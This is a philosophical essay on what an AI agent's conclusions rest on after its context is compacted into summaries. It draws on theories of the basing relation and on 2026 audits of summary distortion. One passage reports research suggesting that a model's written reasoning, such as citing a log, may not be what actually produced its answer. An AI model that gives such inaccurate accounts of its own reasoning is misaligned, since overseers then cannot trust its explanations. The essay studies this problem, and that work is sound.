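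For Sally, the choice between the two expressions matters little, because she has all her premises in mind and can go back through them. The agent at step 90 still has the line about driver X, its equivalent of q, but has lost the log, its equivalent of p. McCain's definition applies at a particular time, so the line can't be based on the log at step 90, and we have to ask what supports it then.

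Flowerree's *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation* shows why this question matters. A bolt of lightning leaves Ann with a lottery ticket at her feet and the belief that, if there is a ticket at her feet, the lottery is rigged in her favour. She infers that it is rigged. Her conclusion meets McCain's three conditions but is plainly unjustified, because it inherits the fault in her premises. Flowerree argues that if McCain also requires the premises to be well based, he faces a regress in which every well-based belief needs another behind it. The regress seems avoidable if the requirement applies only to beliefs, since an experience isn't based on anything. A synchronist could treat the agent's line like an experience, as something the model reads at step 90, much as a person reads a note on her desk. But there must be some reason to trust the note.

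Flowerree also doubts that evidence ever directly causes belief. A state in which p seems true, together with a disposition to believe what seems true, comes between having evidence for p and believing p. If the seeming and the disposition stay fixed, changing the evidence doesn't change the belief, so on McCain's definition no belief would ever be based on evidence. This is a serious problem for the definition when it is applied to people. Something similar holds for a model, because if its final internal states stay fixed, changing its context doesn't change its answer. McCain can leave those states out, since he mainly wants variables that can justify or defeat a belief. He can't so easily leave out the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. But the summary line usually stays in the context with that reasoning, so an engineer can keep the reasoning fixed, change the line and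 see whether the recommendation changes. She can't do this with the log, because the model no longer reads it.

### Time-slice rationality

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend a broader view called time-slice rationality, according to which what it is rational for a person to believe at a time depends only on her mental states at that time. In Hedden's version, her earlier opinions bear on what she should think now in the same way as other people's do, as evidence about what is true.

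That picture fits an agent fairly well, because the model receives its own summary as text, just as it would receive a colleague's. Someone who found a colleague's note reading "fixed in 2.3" would take it seriously but might also wonder how the colleague knew.

One attraction of time-slice theories of justification, according to Frise (2023) in *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, is their simplicity. If the evidence a person still has explains what they are justified in believing, there is no need to mention the past as well. Another attraction comes from a case in Frise (2016), *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*. Smith formed a justified belief some weeks ago and has since forgotten all his evidence for it. At noon a duplicate of Smith pops into existence with the same beliefs, experiences and dispositions. The duplicate has no past in which he could have made a mistake,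 and it seems harsh to call his belief unjustified when Smith's is justified. But if the duplicate's belief is justified, earlier justification can't explain why, because he had none to inherit.

Engineers can make such duplicates by starting a new agent from a copy of an old agent's summary. The new agent never read the log, but if the old agent can reasonably recommend version 2.3, it seems the new one can too.

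Frise's main argument compares the past with the future. Nobody thinks a person is justified in believing something today because she will learn it tomorrow. If the past directly affects what she is justified in believing now and the future doesn't, something must explain the difference. Frise argues that nothing does, and concludes that only the present directly affects justification.

Frise applies this to Kelly's two diners, who arrive at the same tip, one by a sound calculation and the other by a mistake. Before they start, neither is justified in believing that the tip is $3.10, and the first diner gets no credit for the sound calculation she has yet to do. Frise sees no reason why she should get credit for it after she has done it and forgotten the bill, so he holds that the two diners end up equally justified. He also observes that Kelly doesn't describe how things seem to them. If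 $3.10 seems to each diner to follow from something she remembers, a time-slice theorist can say that this seeming justifies both.

One objection to the comparison is that the future is still open, but Frise replies that the diners' whole evening may lie in our past, and the calculation ahead of them still wouldn't justify them at the start. Another is that memory causally links the past to the present, but the present has causal links to the future as well. The best objection is that justification travels only in the direction of causation. Frise answers that nobody has explained why it should. This answer seems too quick, because evidence works by changing what people think, and only earlier events can do that. The diachronic theorist therefore has at least the beginning of an explanation.

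Frise also answers that causal history explains why a person holds a belief, not whether she has good reason to hold it. He concedes that if basing involves causation, and causation takes time, then present facts don't settle whether a belief is doxastically justified, because doxastic justification requires basing. He leaves open whether basing does take time, since a sustaining cause might operate at the same moment as the belief it sustains. In case it does take time, he limits the time-slice view to propositional justification, which concerns only the reasons a person has.

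A time-slice theorist about justification can therefore accept a diachronic account of basing. On this view, the agent's recommendation of version 2.3 is based on the log and the engineer's message, but only the context at step 90 determines whether the agent has good reason to make it. Frise's comparison with the future doesn't rule this out. Nobody can believe something because of an event that hasn't happened yet, so the past and the future clearly differ for basing. The synchronic account of *basing* has to rely on arguments like McCain's.

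### What could take the place of the lost evidence

If the log no longer supports the line about driver X, something else the agent has now must support it, or the recommendation has no support. Synchronists usually appeal to the fact that one seems to remember something, or to evidence that one's memory is reliable.

John Pollock held that seeming to recall something gives a person a *prima facie* reason to believe it. According to Frise, others say the support comes from the way recollection feels, from its persistence despite contrary evidence, or from the evidence it gives that the person was justified earlier. Some synchronists appeal to a person's disposition to recollect her beliefs to explain how they are justified when she isn't thinking about them.

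In an agent, the nearest equivalent is the way the line appears in the context. The harness presents it as part of a record of progress so far, and the model tends to continue from such a record as if it were established. It is hard to say whether anything *seems* true to a model, but a synchronist could require only that the agent receives the content as already found out and is disposed to rely on it, without requiring any feeling.

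Even so, this substitute is poorer than human recall, because text doesn't vary in vividness. People are more confident of what they recall easily, and Frise argues that someone who recalls a fact dimly is less justified in believing it than someone who recalls it vividly. But the line "Fixed in 2.3" reads the same whether it came from a test report or an engineer's guess. Only words such as "probably" could mark the difference, and the summariser left them out.

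Someone might instead appeal to reliability, reasoning that most of what she remembers has turned out to be true, so this probably is too. Dogramaci, in *Forget and Forgive*, objects that this is circular, because a person can't check the accuracy of her past beliefs without relying on memory. The belief that memory is reliable might be justified by default, but then it has no positive reasons to pass on to the beliefs that depend on it.

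Agents can avoid this circularity because engineers can save the originals and compare them with the summaries. Suppose the engineers find that the summariser keeps 95 per cent of figures but only 40 per cent of hedges, and put this result into the agent's context. The agent then has independent evidence for trusting a count and a good reason to doubt that anyone tested version 2.3. Without such a report, it can rely only on its surroundings and what the model learned in training about how summaries go wrong.

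Giving an agent this evidence doesn't ensure that the agent bases its conclusion on it. If the agent would recommend the upgrade in the same way without the report, the developer has given it better reasons, but on McCain's definition the report isn't part of the basis for its recommendation.

### Forgetting good evidence and forgetting bad evidence

Goldman devised a pair of cases to show that no present substitute can do the job. Sakuragi (2024), in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence*, quotes both. In one, a woman reads in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy. She keeps the belief, forgets the source and meets no further evidence either way. Goldman says that her belief is still justified. In the other, everything is the same except that she read it in the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. Goldman says that this belief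 is unjustified, although she has forgotten its source too. (She is another Sally, so "the *Times* reader" and "the *Enquirer* reader" are clearer names.)

The two cases create a dilemma for the synchronist. If something special to the *Times* reader now justifies her belief, then most people, who lack it, would be unjustified in most of their beliefs, because they have forgotten where those beliefs came from. If something common justifies it, such as seeming to remember, then the *Enquirer* reader has that too, and her belief has become justified because she forgot how poor her evidence was.

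McCain (2015), in *Is Forgotten Evidence a Problem for Evidentialism?*, denies that these cases ever leave a person with a justified belief and no evidence for it. Sakuragi reports one of McCain's points, that someone who remembers a fact usually has plenty of present evidence for it. This is plausible for broccoli, whose benefits are common knowledge. The point answers the worry that forgetting leads to widespread scepticism, but it doesn't distinguish between the two readers, who may have the same common knowledge. Nor can we assume that an agent has plenty of other evidence, since its context may contain several findings that support the line about driver X, or only the line itself.

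Sakuragi argues that the two readers' present states do differ, and that this difference explains why only one of them is justified. On this view, keeping a belief requires both storing it and having a network of dispositions, such as the ability to connect it with other things one knows. Sakuragi imagines an eight-digit number that keeps coming to mind. It is an old friend's telephone number, but someone who could connect it to nothing else would come to treat it as random and eventually forget it. The *Times* reader probably still has the habits that led her to a good source, so she will keep finding good evidence about broccoli. The *Enquirer* reader will probably either forget the belief or support it with more bad evidence.

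This is convincing as a description of typical people, and Sakuragi accepts its consequences for atypical ones. A *Times* reader who has lost everything except the seeming is no longer justified, and an *Enquirer* reader who has since come to rely on good sources may be. But the reply doesn't apply to agents. A line in a summary stays there without a network of dispositions, because the harness sends it to the model at every step whether or not anything connects with it. Two agents that run on the same model also have the same trained habits, regardless of how well each read its log.

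Dogramaci accepts that forgetting can make an irrational belief rational. In his example, a coffee addict named Joe came to believe by wishful thinking that coffee is healthy, and has forgotten how he came to believe it. If the belief is now rational, Joe has laundered it by forgetting its origin, but if it is still irrational, he is stuck with it, because he has no reason to change his mind. New evidence would only partly correct this, since he would combine it with confidence that was already too high.

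Dogramaci responds by appealing to the purpose of calling beliefs irrational, which he argues is to make people's testimony more trustworthy. Criticising Joe now can't serve that purpose, because he has lost track of the episode in which he went wrong, so Dogramaci infers that "irrational" doesn't apply to Joe's present belief. He recognises that this step from what a word is useful for to what it is true of can be disputed. His argument also gives a different result for agents. An engineer with the saved history can still trace the mistake that the agent at step 90 has lost track of. Criticising the agent's badly founded conclusion can lead her to rewrite the summariser's instructions, which makes later conclusions more trustworthy. By Dogramaci's test, then, there may be good reason to call the agent's conclusion unjustified, even if Joe's belief isn't irrational.

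### Two agents with the same summary

Suppose two agents running on the same model each read a log of 412 requests. In the first agent's log, 31 of 100 requests through driver X timed out, compared with 6 of 312 through driver Y. The second agent's log has the same figures with the drivers swapped, but the agent mixes up the columns. The harness compacts both contexts, and both summaries contain the line "driver X causes the timeouts: 31 of 100 requests, against 6 of 312". Both agents then read that version 2.3 replaces driver X, and both recommend the upgrade. Their contexts are identical from compaction onwards.

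A synchronist must conclude that the two recommendations have the same basis, since the same line plays the same part in both. If she is also a time-slice theorist about justification, she must add that the two agents have equally good reason to make their recommendations. Part of this is easy to accept, because neither agent can tell which of the two it is, so nobody could give them different advice about what to conclude at step 90.

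A defender of the synchronic account can also explain why an engineer who has read both histories should follow one recommendation and ignore the other. The engineer has both logs, so her own present evidence supports the first agent's recommendation. This explanation is sensible, and it doesn't require the two agents to have different evidence now.

The synchronic account has more trouble explaining compaction itself. Just before compaction, the second agent had good reason to give up its claim, because a log in its context contradicted it. Just after, it has as much reason to believe the claim as the first agent has. It learned nothing in between, and its position improved because the harness deleted the evidence against it. The first agent may have lost support, because compaction replaced its full log with one line. A synchronist can reply that the second agent read the log badly, and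 that we can criticise that reading without criticising the later recommendation. But then an agent could make any claim more reasonable by deleting the evidence against it.

The rival view has trouble with such pairs too. Frise describes two people who learned the same fact from different history books and have forgotten which. Both now discover that one of the books is full of errors. If only the person who read that book loses her justification, she loses it through a discovery whose relevance she can't see. If neither loses it, forgetting a source protects a belief from criticism. Similarly, if the two agents learned that the server behind one of their logs mislabels its columns, both would react the same way, since neither summary records where it came from. A synchronist can say that both react reasonably, but she has to accept that forgetting a source protects their conclusions from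 criticism.

McCain's distinction also allows her to say that the first recommendation *depends on* a correct reading and the second on a misreading. This is accurate, but Sally's conclusion could be justified by what it depended on because she still had her earlier premises, whereas neither agent still has its log. If dependence on a lost log still affects whether a conclusion is justified, then the past matters directly, contrary to the synchronic account. If it doesn't, the second recommendation is as well founded as the first. That result is acceptable as a judgement of what each agent could reasonably do with its context, but not as an answer to a user who asks whether the log supports the advice.

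## Four other accounts of what the conclusion rests on

The diachronic and synchronic accounts both trace a conclusion to its causes but disagree about how far back to go. A user who wants to know whether the log supports the advice could instead ask whether the agent would withdraw its recommendation of version 2.3 if the log turned out to be corrupt.

### Whether the conclusion would fall with the evidence

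Ian Evans built a theory of basing on questions of that kind. As Schönherr (2022) summarizes its core in *Doxastic justification through dispositions to cause*, a person's belief rests on a given reason exactly when losing that reason would tend to make her reconsider the belief. The theory gives the expected result for the two jurors. If someone discredited the testimony, Miss Knowit would reconsider her verdict and Miss Not wouldn't.

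It also suits beliefs that nobody is thinking about. *Epistemic Reasons and the Basing Relation* (2001), a University of Arizona dissertation, defends a divided theory for this reason. When a person is actively thinking, some thoughts cause others, and basing is a causal relation. Her background beliefs, however, belong to a single state whose parts don't sustain one another. Calling one of them the basis of another describes how she would think and act if things were different. An agent's summary is a little like that state, because its lines don't act on each other. At step 60, while the agent is busy with something else, the basis of "fixed in 2.3" is most naturally understood in terms of what the model would write under other conditions.

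Evans's theory has different implications for driver X depending on how the agent loses the evidence. When the harness removed the log and the message at step 40, the agent kept the claim about version 2.3, so it evidently was not disposed to drop the claim when the evidence left its context. If forgetting counts as losing a reason, the log and the message are not part of the basis at step 90. The summary line probably is, because without it the agent would have little reason to mention version 2.3.

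People also lose a reason when they learn that it was never any good. Suppose the user replies that the log was corrupt. The agent has just written "because the log shows it", so it may well withdraw the whole recommendation, including the part about version 2.3, which didn't come from the log. If the user says that the engineer was thinking of a different driver, the agent may change nothing, because it doesn't know that an engineer's message was its source. On this account, the log is part of the basis and the message isn't. A summary that named its sources could reverse the result, even if the agent had read the same material. Experiments would be needed to show how agents respond to such news.

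Paul Moser's definition, which he limits to inferential knowledge, combines a disposition with a cause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a person's belief in P is based on a reason Q when her belief in Q and her association of P with Q sustain her belief in P without deviance. To associate them, she must at some time have been directly aware that Q supports P, though she needn't have put this into words. She must also still be disposed to turn her attention to Q when she considers only her evidence for P.

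Neither document meets both conditions for the claim about version 2.3. The model drew the claim from the engineer's message while the message was in its context, but at step 90 nothing directs the agent back to the message. The agent does turn to the log, but nothing in the log ever supported a claim about version 2.3.

The main problem for dispositional theories is that someone can be disposed to give up a belief when they lose something that isn't its basis. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye describes Joe, who always runs when he thinks he is late for class, and who believes he is running whenever he is. His belief that he is late regularly leads to his belief that he is running, but it isn't his reason for it. Ye uses the case against Turri, who thinks a belief is based on whatever causes it, provided the causing manifests a cognitive habit. The case also seems to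 work against Evans, because if Joe learned that the class was cancelled, he would slow to a walk and stop believing that he was running. Similarly, an engineer could give a harness a rule that deletes any summary line tagged with a source once someone marks that source as unreliable. Marking the log as unreliable would then remove the recommendation even if the log had played no part in the model's reasoning.

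A dispositional theorist can reply that the revision must come from the believer's own response to the loss, not from her legs or a deletion rule. This is plausible, but it requires a way to tell the believer's own responses from other causes of the revision, which is the old problem of deviant causal chains. Vahid, in *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation*, argues that earlier appeals to dispositions fail to exclude deviant chains, though he proposes a dispositional account of his own.

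### Taking something to be a good reason

When the agent writes "because the log shows it", it treats the log as a good reason. On a doxastic theory of basing, if a person believes that something is a good reason for her conclusion, that belief is enough to make it her reason.

The case for such theories comes from Keith Lehrer's example of the superstitious lawyer, which Swain also tried to accommodate. The lawyer has a sound proof that his client is innocent, but he believes it only because of his tarot cards. Lehrer thought that the proof could still give the lawyer knowledge. If so, and if knowledge needs a good basis, the lawyer's belief is based on a proof that doesn't cause it, and the obvious link between the belief and the proof is that he recognises the proof as sound. Goldman is unconvinced. When he clearly imagines that the lawyer believes only because of the cards, it seems wrong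 to him to say that the lawyer knows his client is innocent.

Joseph Tolliver's version of the theory has three conditions. A person bases her belief that b on a reason r at a time t if and only if:

1. she believes both b and r at t;
2. she believes at t that the truth of r is evidence for b; and
3. if she came to believe r for the first time at t, she would become more confident that b is at least as likely as she takes it to be.

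The last condition deals with Tolliver's own pendulum case. The calculated period wouldn't make the student more confident of the length, since she needed the length to calculate it.

At step 90 the agent no longer has the counts, so r can't be the proposition that 31 of the 37 timeouts went through driver X. But r could be the proposition that *the log shows that version 2.3 fixes the problem*. The agent accepts this, takes it as evidence, and would presumably become more confident of the upgrade if it were learning it for the first time. So the recommendation is based on a false claim about the log, and the engineer's message is not part of the basis. An agent that had never opened a log could have exactly the same basis if its summary happened to mention one.

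Critics object that, on this account, a rationalisation can count as the basis of a belief. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him. Exidor tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. It would be absurd to conclude that Ezekiel's belief about where he left his shoes is now based on his belief in God.

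Ram Neta's example, which Schönherr quotes, is closer to an agent's situation. Toshiro watches a CNN report that Russian forces have bombed civilian targets in Syria. He believes the report and considers CNN trustworthy. But subliminal messages from his television gave him the belief a few milliseconds before he took in the broadcast, and briefly left him unable to combine the report with his trust in CNN. He would cite the broadcast, but it doesn't explain why he believes the report. Similarly, a model might blame driver X because its training data was full of complaints about that driver, and then cite a log that made no difference. A developer could produce such cases by accident. If she instructs the summariser to give a source for every finding, it may attach "because of the log" to a claim that came from elsewhere. On a simple doxastic theory, her instruction would change the basis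 of the agent's later conclusions.

One reply is that a belief about the reason counts only if it came about in the right way. Korcz requires that both the reason and the conclusion helped to produce it. Ezekiel's belief came from Exidor, so it doesn't count. A summariser's "because of the log" would likewise count only if the log had led to the claim. But Korcz allows only reasons that the person still has, so the lost log can't be a basis on his version.

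### Ye's causal version

Ye requires more of the belief about the reason. Ye holds that a belief is based on a reason if and only if the reason causes the belief, and does so because the person believes that the reason supports it. Ye explains that "because" with Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. A mouse click triggers a movement on the screen, but the engineers who built the computer caused it to respond to clicks that way. Similarly, a reason triggers a belief, and the person's view that it is a good reason explains why it can. On this account, Toshiro's belief isn't based on the broadcast, because the broadcast didn't cause it. The man who spilled his tea doesn't base his belief that his leg hurts on seeing Sylvia, because he doesn't take seeing her as evidence that it hurts.

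Unlike McCain, Ye allows the chain from reason to belief to be long. Someone who infers B from A and then C from B can base C on A, even if she saw no connection between A and C when she started. But she must take A to support C by the time she reaches C.

For the log to be a basis, the driver X agent must therefore already believe that the log supports the recommendation when it makes the recommendation at step 90. The summary line doesn't mention the log. If the model first recommends version 2.3 and then adds "because the log shows it", that belief comes too late to explain the recommendation. A line that read "driver X causes the timeouts, because of the log" might supply the belief in time. An engineer could test this by deleting the last four words. If the agent relied on the shortened line just as readily, its view of the log probably didn't affect the recommendation, and the log wouldn't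 be a basis. For the claim about version 2.3, Ye's account leaves only the summary line as a basis. The message helped to cause that claim, but the agent no longer takes the message to support anything, and the log that the agent cites was never the source.

Ye adds that a belief is *properly* based on a reason only if the person is justified in thinking that the reason supports it. A detective who trusts good fingerprint evidence because he read in his tea leaves that he should has based his belief on that evidence, but improperly. Ye uses this condition to explain the effect of evidence about one's own reliability. If the detective learns that someone has impaired his reasoning by drugging his coffee, the fingerprints still point to the same suspect, but he can no longer justifiably believe that they do. Similarly, if engineers told the agent that its summariser keeps only 40 per cent of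 hedges, its total evidence might still favour the upgrade, but it could no longer move from "fixed in 2.3" to a firm recommendation without allowing for the lost hedges.

The usual objection is that requiring a belief about support is too demanding for ordinary believers, since small children form good beliefs without any opinion about evidence. Ye answers that the required belief can be as simple as "if this, then that", and that a person can hold it without thinking about it. Ye says it is far from obvious that a two-year-old who lacks even that belief has properly based beliefs. The requirement also threatens a regress, because the belief about support seems to need a proper basis of its own. Ye stops the regress at basic rules such as *modus ponens* (from "p" and "if p then q", infer "q"), which people can justifiably accept without further reasons.

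Siegel would drop the requirement. *Inference without Reckoning* argues that people regularly draw inferences without representing what they are responding to, or why. Shea's *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* takes a middle position. It holds that a person must have some appreciation that the conclusion follows, but that this could be a feeling rather than a second belief. If Siegel is right, an agent could infer its recommendation from the summary line without any view about how good the line is as evidence.

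### The summary as a report

If a summary reaches the agent much as a colleague's note would, one could say the recommendation is based on a report. A story in Barnett's *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* helps to test this idea. A detective concludes from his clues that Professor Plum committed a murder, and he tells the chief of police without going over the clues again. Barnett holds that the detective's justification still depends on how good the clues were, while the chief's depends on his own reasons for trusting the detective. Years later, the detective has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion, and finds the conclusion written in a long-lost diary. Barnett thinks the detective is now in the chief's position.

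If the agent at step 90 is like the detective with his diary, its recommendation is based on the report that version 2.3 fixes the driver and on any reasons it has to trust that report. The log and the message were reasons only for the writer of the report.

Some philosophers would let the writer's reasons count for the reader as well. On the view that Barnett calls transmissivism, which he attributes to Owens and Frederick Schmitt and finds in Burge, a hearer's belief can be justified by the speaker's reasons even if the hearer never learns what they are. Barnett's argument against this view uses two speakers. Sherlock says that p, for good reasons, and Clouseau says that q, for bad ones, but you have no evidence that either is the more reliable. A transmissivist has to say that you ought to believe p and ought not to believe q. Barnett argues as follows:

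1. If you ought not to believe q, you ought to withhold belief from q.
2. You ought not to believe p while withholding belief from q, because you have no reason to trust Sherlock more than Clouseau.
3. So it can't be true both that you ought to believe p and that you ought to withhold belief from q.
4. So it can't be true both that you ought to believe p and that you ought not to believe q.

The step from 2 to 3 assumes that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. Barnett argues that a weaker form of the reasoning still works if justification only permits beliefs and never requires them.

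One line of the driver X summary puts the agent in this position. "Driver X causes the timeouts" came from a count, and "fixed in 2.3" came from a guess. An agent that doesn't know where either claim came from has no basis for accepting one and doubting the other, unless it has some general reason to distrust claims about fixes.

Barnett doesn't think ordinary memory works like this. Suppose you came to believe p on Monday for good reasons and q on Tuesday for bad ones, and by Wednesday you have forgotten nothing. You still have your reasons, even when you aren't thinking of them, so you can reasonably keep p and give up q. You couldn't reasonably do that with two old diary entries if you had forgotten the reasons for both. An agent whose log is still in its context can go back to the figures, just as you can go back to your reasons on Wednesday. After compaction, it can no longer do this,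 and the summary is more like the diary.

But agents don't usually treat their summaries as reports. Like Tamati with Fermat's theorem, the driver X agent seems to reason from a claim about a driver, without a premise about who wrote it down. A defender of the testimony view can borrow a variant of the memory theory that Barnett mentions, on which an apparent memory itself supports a belief, whether or not the person notices that she is having one. The text of the summary could be the agent's basis in the same way. This brings the testimony view close to the synchronic account, but the testimony view still raises the further question of how far the agent should trust whoever wrote the text.

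### One agent or several

Barnett's story suggests that even if the agent is the same subject before and after compaction, that doesn't settle what its conclusion rests on. The detective is one person throughout, yet his diary still serves him as testimony. Being the same subject may be necessary for remembering something, but it doesn't make relying on a note a case of remembering. Barnett also considers the proposal that people are answerable for their own past reasoning, so that a careless old entry in one's own diary can't justify a belief even if a stranger's careless word could. He rejects it because the diary's owner can't tell the careless entry from a careful one, and so couldn't reasonably believe one and doubt the other.

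It is also unclear what the subject would be. If it is the trained model, compaction changes nothing, but the same model is also working on many unrelated tasks, so a copy helping a stranger with a recipe would count as the subject that read the log. If it is a single run of the model, each step has a new subject. Even a sentence the agent wrote one step earlier, while the whole log was in context, would then be another subject's testimony, and compaction would make no special difference.

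The diachronic account needs a single reasoner, and the most natural candidate is the whole process that carries out the task, made up of the model, the harness and the accumulating record. This process survives compaction and includes both the reading of the log and the recommendation. But an engineer can start two new agents from one summary. Both would continue the old process equally well, and they can't both be identical to it, since they aren't identical to each other. If nobody makes such copies, it seems reasonable to treat the process as one agent. That gives the account its single reasoner but doesn't show that the summary is memory.

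Suppose the harness has a smaller model summarize the history for the larger one. On the testimony view, the kind of basis stays the same, because Barnett treats a note from one's former self and a note from another person alike, but the amount of trust the note deserves changes. If the smaller model is worse at keeping hedges and nothing in the context shows who wrote the line, the agent can't adjust for it. The larger model read the log earlier in the task, so on Swain's definition the log can still be part of the basis. If the smaller model had instead read the log by itself and returned only its finding, the log could not be part of the main agent's basis, because the main agent would never have had it. The main agent would then be in the position of the chief of police, and the smaller model in that of the detective.

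### The denial that language models base anything on reasons

Each of these accounts assumes that the recommendation is based on something. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing. He gave a model two kinds of engineering problem, in trials of ten rounds, and scored its actions separately from its explanations of why they would work. In one, the model chose among 12 compiler instructions to make a program run faster, and saw only indirect measurements of the hardware. In the other, it chose among 24 settings for training a neural network, and saw directly how the training was going.

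| Task | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler instructions | 72% | 41% |
| Neural network training | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler run, the model explained that its change would reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2 per cent. In a training run, the model correctly identified what had made the training unstable, but its remedy failed and the error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17. Chacón Sartori infers that the "because of" relation is missing in both cases, since in neither did a correct explanation lead to a successful action.

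The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. The explanations Chacón Sartori scored were about the hardware or the training, not about why the model chose as it did. A person who takes a herbal remedy because she thinks it kills bacteria takes it for that reason, even if it works by reducing inflammation. A doctor can base a treatment on a correct diagnosis and the treatment can still fail. Testing whether an action was based on an explanation would require changing the explanation and seeing whether the action changed too. The study also has limits that Chacón Sartori acknowledges. Two domains can establish that such a mismatch is possible but not how common it is, his measure of explanations is a proxy, and its absolute values could be off by 10 to 15 points.

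A better argument for the denial starts from what inference is. *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, contrasts two approaches. Engineers who study whether a model's written reasoning is faithful have mostly looked at patterns of input and output. In the philosophical tradition, a thinker who infers something interprets the evidence and draws the conclusion *because of* that interpretation. A model could have all the right patterns without drawing its conclusions this way. The speaker also warns that the philosophical tradition risks making inference too intellectual, and Siegel's argument suggests the same. If people often infer without knowing what they are responding to, a model's lack of such knowledge can't show that it never infers.

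There is also evidence that a model's written reasoning may not produce its answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work effectively in place of a readable chain of thought. This finding is a good reason to doubt "because the log shows it" as an account of how the agent reached its recommendation. But it doesn't show that the recommendation has no basis, because a model that answers correctly after a row of dots must be using the question.

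If models don't have reasons, the driver X recommendation was never based on the log, even at step 5 when every figure was in the context, so compaction didn't remove its basis. An engineer would still need to know which text to correct and what the agent would do if she corrected it. Those questions are about causes and dispositions, so someone who denies that models have reasons can ask them too.

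The table gives each account's verdict on the recommendation at step 90, when the summary line names no source.

| Account | What the recommendation is based on | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Diachronic | The log, the message and the summary line, though it treats the message's guess as a finding | A line that didn't derive from the log and the message by a suitable route |
| Synchronic | The summary line | The return of the log or the message to the context |
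| Dispositional | The summary line, and also the log if the agent would withdraw on learning that the log was corrupt | A summary with sources, which could make the agent respond to news about the message |
| Doxastic | The log, because the agent takes it to be a good reason; on Ye's version, only the summary line | A different view of its reasons; on Ye's version, an earlier belief about the log that helped the log to produce the recommendation |
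| Testimony | The summary, as a report whose writer relied on the log and the message | A successful defence of transmissivism, which would let the writer's reasons count for the reader |
| Denial | Nothing | Evidence that models draw conclusions because of how they interpret their evidence |

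## How compression changes the evidence an agent later cites

By step 90, the driver X agent has one line of summary in place of a log and a message. On a diachronic account, its recommendation can be traced back to the log and message only if the summary kept enough of their content. On a synchronic account, the recommendation's grounds are only as good as the summary. The grounds depend heavily on the summariser on both accounts, and in 2026 several groups measured what summarisers keep, drop and change.

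If summaries often garble the evidence, the diachronic account of basing may be correct but apply to few of an agent's conclusions. If summaries usually keep claims but drop the doubts about them, a synchronist has to accept that compaction routinely gives agents grounds that look stronger than the original evidence.

### Five ways a record can go wrong

Most of the distortions that researchers report are of five kinds. The driver X case can illustrate all of them, with small changes to the story:

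- Omission: the summary has "driver X causes the timeouts" but leaves out the counts, or the traffic figures that would show whether the counts mean anything.
- Loss of hedges and attribution: the engineer's "probably fixed in 2.3, not tested" becomes "fixed in 2.3", with no mention of the engineer.
- A plan recorded as a fact: the agent intends to try version 2.3 on a spare server, and the summary has "tried 2.3 on a spare server".
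- Separate facts joined by an unsupported cause: the timeouts began on Tuesday, the team installed driver X on Tuesday, and the summary has "installing driver X started the timeouts".
- Partial citation: the summary cites only the log for a claim that needed both the log and the message.

A claim with a partial citation may be entirely correct. The other distortions change or remove part of the content, and they are hard to catch because they often add no false statement.

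*FACTWASH* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The memory system stores a claim that Alice became an administrator on 3 August 2026, and a later step gives her access she never had. The paper calls this kind of rewrite factwashing, because it keeps a claim but removes its epistemic standing, meaning how certain the claim was and who made it. The stored claim may then be uncorrectable, because nobody can tell where it came from, or falsely confident, because it has lost its hedge. A measure of factual accuracy counts it as correct in both cases. (Alice's case seems to contain a plain error as well, since a promotion needn't make anyone an administrator.)

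### An audit of 400 stored memories

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) reports the most detailed check of stored claims against their sources. Liu and Zhao took 400 memories that automatic systems had written from long conversations, 200 from each of two public collections. Each memory cited passages in the conversation. Two language models independently judged whether the cited passages supported the memory, then judged it again with up to 12 more passages, which a keyword search had found in the part of the conversation that preceded the memory. A third model settled disagreements, and human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with the labels 96 per cent of the time.

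A memory counted as supported only if the passages supported every part of its meaning. For "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", the passages had to show that the user moved to Boston, had a new job, and moved because of it.

The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5 per cent of the memories in one collection and 51 per cent in the other. In both collections, the wider history supplied the missing support for nearly 60 per cent of those memories, which left between 17 and 21 per cent of all memories unsupported. An engineer who relied on the citations alone would therefore have thought that almost half of the memories lacked adequate evidence, when closer to a fifth did.

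This slightly favors the diachronic account, because much of what looks like a missing connection to the evidence is only a missing citation. But the audit tests whether the history *supports* a memory, not whether the memory came from the supporting passages. A memory writer that guessed correctly would pass, just as Miss Not's verdict agreed with testimony she hadn't based it on, so the audit doesn't show how many of the supported memories are based on their evidence.

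In one unsupported memory, the writer combined two of the distortions by turning a hope into an activity and linking two facts that the conversation never connected. In the conversation, Sharon Brown hopes to establish a sports academy, and a separate passage describes her social network as supportive. According to the stored memory, she is actively building the academy and her network is supporting that effort.

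Liu and Zhao then tested whether a model could keep such memories out of the store. Three open models of 30 to 70 billion parameters selected which memories to admit, under three conditions. The table gives the share of the 78 unsupported or contradicted memories that each model admitted.

| Model | Cited passages only | Wider history | Wider history, with each part of the meaning checked |
|---|---|---|---|
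| Qwen | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Llama | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

Seeing more of the conversation helped the models keep good memories whose citations were incomplete. Gemma, for example, kept 95.5 per cent of these, compared with 58 per cent when it had only the citations. But the extra passages also made Gemma and Llama more likely to keep unsupported memories.

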